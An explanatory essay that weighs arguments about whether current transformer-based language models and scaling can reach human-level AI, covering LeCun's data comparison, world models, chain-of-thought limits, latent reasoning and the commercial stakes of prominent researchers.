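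But models don't have to learn as efficiently as people to keep improving. If a developer can generate millions of programming problems and check the answers, inefficient learning costs more money but doesn't stop progress. Inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or one company's unusual equipment. In those cases, the argument for a better learning method is strong, but nobody has shown that the transformer causes the inefficiency.

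### Sixty terabytes of text and a hundred of sight

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models are learning from the wrong material. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports his calculation. A typical model trains on 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes, taken from a large part of the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which he puts at nearly 100 terabytes (the exact product is 115). So a small child has taken in more data through sight alone than a language model does in training.

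However, the number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing, because the view barely changes. Text is also redundant, but less so. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a model could compress each token to about 2.9 bits, which would reduce 20 trillion tokens to about 7 terabytes.

Nobody knows the equivalent figure for sight, but it could be very small. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a child's first four years come to 72 megabytes. That probably greatly underestimates what a child learns, since it measures what people do and not what changes in their brains. But the choice of measure can change the total by a factor of over a million. People born blind also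 learn to talk and reason, with far fewer bytes from their senses.

LeCun's calculation also counts against the idea that data is running out. YouTube has said that people upload over 500 hours of video a minute, so the site gains 16,000 hours in about half an hour. The difficulty is getting a model to learn from video.

LeCun's preferred approach is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Meta released one, V-JEPA 2, in 2025, while he still worked there. It was trained on over a million hours of video to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts of a scene instead of every pixel. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Google DeepMind's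 Genie 3, another world model from 2025, turns a written prompt into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes.

V-JEPA 2's robot results are good evidence that models can learn things from video that are hard to get from text. But the model was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it is much clumsier than the child. It is also a transformer, and its main novelties are the training data and what the network predicts, so it is better evidence for changing the training method than for changing the architecture.

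LeCun goes further in an interview covered by Xataka, a Spanish technology site. He says that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI, and that these models have enormous memory and retrieval abilities but don't invent new solutions. His claim that they don't invent solutions is hard to reconcile with the proofs that models helped to find in 2026. He could still be right that scaling won't produce human-level AI, since proving theorems doesn't require understanding how a cup will fall.

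### A fixed number of steps per token

Anil's other complaint is about the transformer itself, which puts every token through the same number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred, whether the next token is obvious or depends on a long calculation.

A network's layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a layer can do only a few of them, a network with 80 layers can't work through them all before it has to write something. Sometimes it can find a shortcut or do parts of the work in parallel, but theorists have shown that, on standard assumptions, some problems have no shortcut short enough for a fixed number of layers.

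Written reasoning gets around this limit. The model writes an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input, and then runs through all its layers again to produce the next token. Over ten thousand tokens of reasoning, an 80-layer model can perform up to 800,000 layer computations in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time. It doesn't prove that training will find the right steps.

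Very little information can pass from the top layer back to the bottom, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it came from might contain 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits.

Written reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of compute, which is why Anil calls it a patch. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds. Generating them with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, for each question.

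Writing out the reasoning can still take less compute than extra training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that reasoning improves results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would. For a model like Chinchilla, that much training would take an extra 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reasoning would use less compute than this until people had asked about 3.8 billion questions. ChatGPT's users were sending that many messages every day and a half in 2025, so for a popular product it would take less compute to make the network do more of the work without writing it down.

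Some developers are trying to build models that reason in "latent space", passing vectors along instead of words. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the startup Pathway, discusses such models in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026). *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version, a 3.5-billion-parameter transformer that can run some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Extra repetitions improved its results on reasoning tests, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would normally use.

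This objection is the most clearly about architecture of the four. But written reasoning already gets past the limit on what a model can compute, so solving this problem would mainly make answers cheaper and faster. It may also reduce safety, because people can read written reasoning but not vectors.

### Who thinks what, and what they are selling

Most of the people in this debate have money riding on it:

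| Who | What they think is missing | Where the change would come | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tworek and Anil | Learning after deployment, and deeper computation | Architecture and learning algorithm | Core Automation, which sought $500 million to $1 billion |
| Sutskever | Human-like generalisation | Not disclosed | Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by late 2025 |
| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world | Mostly data and training objective | AMI Labs, his world-model company |
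| Sutton and Javed | Learning from the model's own experience | Mostly learning algorithm | Oak Lab |
| François Chollet | Coping with unfamiliar problems | Architecture, combined with a search for short programs | Ndea, his research company |
| Dario Amodei | Nothing fundamental | More of the present methods | Anthropic, which he runs |

Tworek takes a more moderate position than his fundraising suggests, granting that current architectures can still improve. Neither he nor Anil thinks a successor must abandon the transformer. Core Automation is working on new learning algorithms as well as architectures meant to scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Anil argues that developers have to design the algorithms, architectures and hardware together.

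In 2024, before reasoning models came out, ARC creator François Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Reasoning models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the claim that they can't cope with unfamiliar problems, though the scores don't show how much the models had practised.

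David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will matter less and less. They say agents should learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results in the world, such as a user's heart rate or an exam grade. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

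Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He says the world is so much more complicated than any simulation that a model has to keep learning from the world itself. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, for which experts would first have to work out what a good simulation looks like. When Sequoia Capital's Sonya Huang pointed out that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulators, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting them. Both are right, since simulation works but takes human labor, much as developers have to pay for reinforcement learning environments today.

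Sutton also claims, too strongly, that no AI system both learns a model of its world and plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, on which Silver worked, learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari games in 2019 and used it to plan. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggests that most researchers side with the critics. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But about two-thirds of the respondents were academics, who may know less about companies' unpublished work, and the survey came before most of the results described in the previous section. The question also didn't separate architecture from training methods, so someone who expected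 reinforcement learning to produce AGI could have answered either way, depending on whether they considered it a current approach.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view that October. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he said the lack of continual learning was one of the main limits of AI agents, and he expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve.

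The most recent expert assessment comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which convenes a panel every five years. In November 2026 its 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But it also found that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

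None of those three requires replacing the transformer. The panel also doesn't expect progress to stop. The last of its 12 conclusions is that five more years at the current pace should bring just as many surprises (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

Leaders of the big laboratories are more confident. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, has told Sequoia Capital that the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already happened. Amodei writes of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, equivalent to 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. LeCun calls this complete nonsense. Amodei's argument relies on feedback. Models already write much of the code used to build their successors, and he expects them to take over more of the research. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Where's the "intelligence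 explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam disputes that automating research will make progress suddenly take off.

People inside the companies also disagree. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) reports that Tworek left OpenAI after struggling to get resources for his projects and disagreeing with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the direction of research.

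The two camps may be closer than they sound. If present models become good enough at research, they could help find the next architecture, which would vindicate both the laboratories' method and the critics' view of what was missing. Core Automation is also planning for models to do this work, since its first project is to automate its own research.
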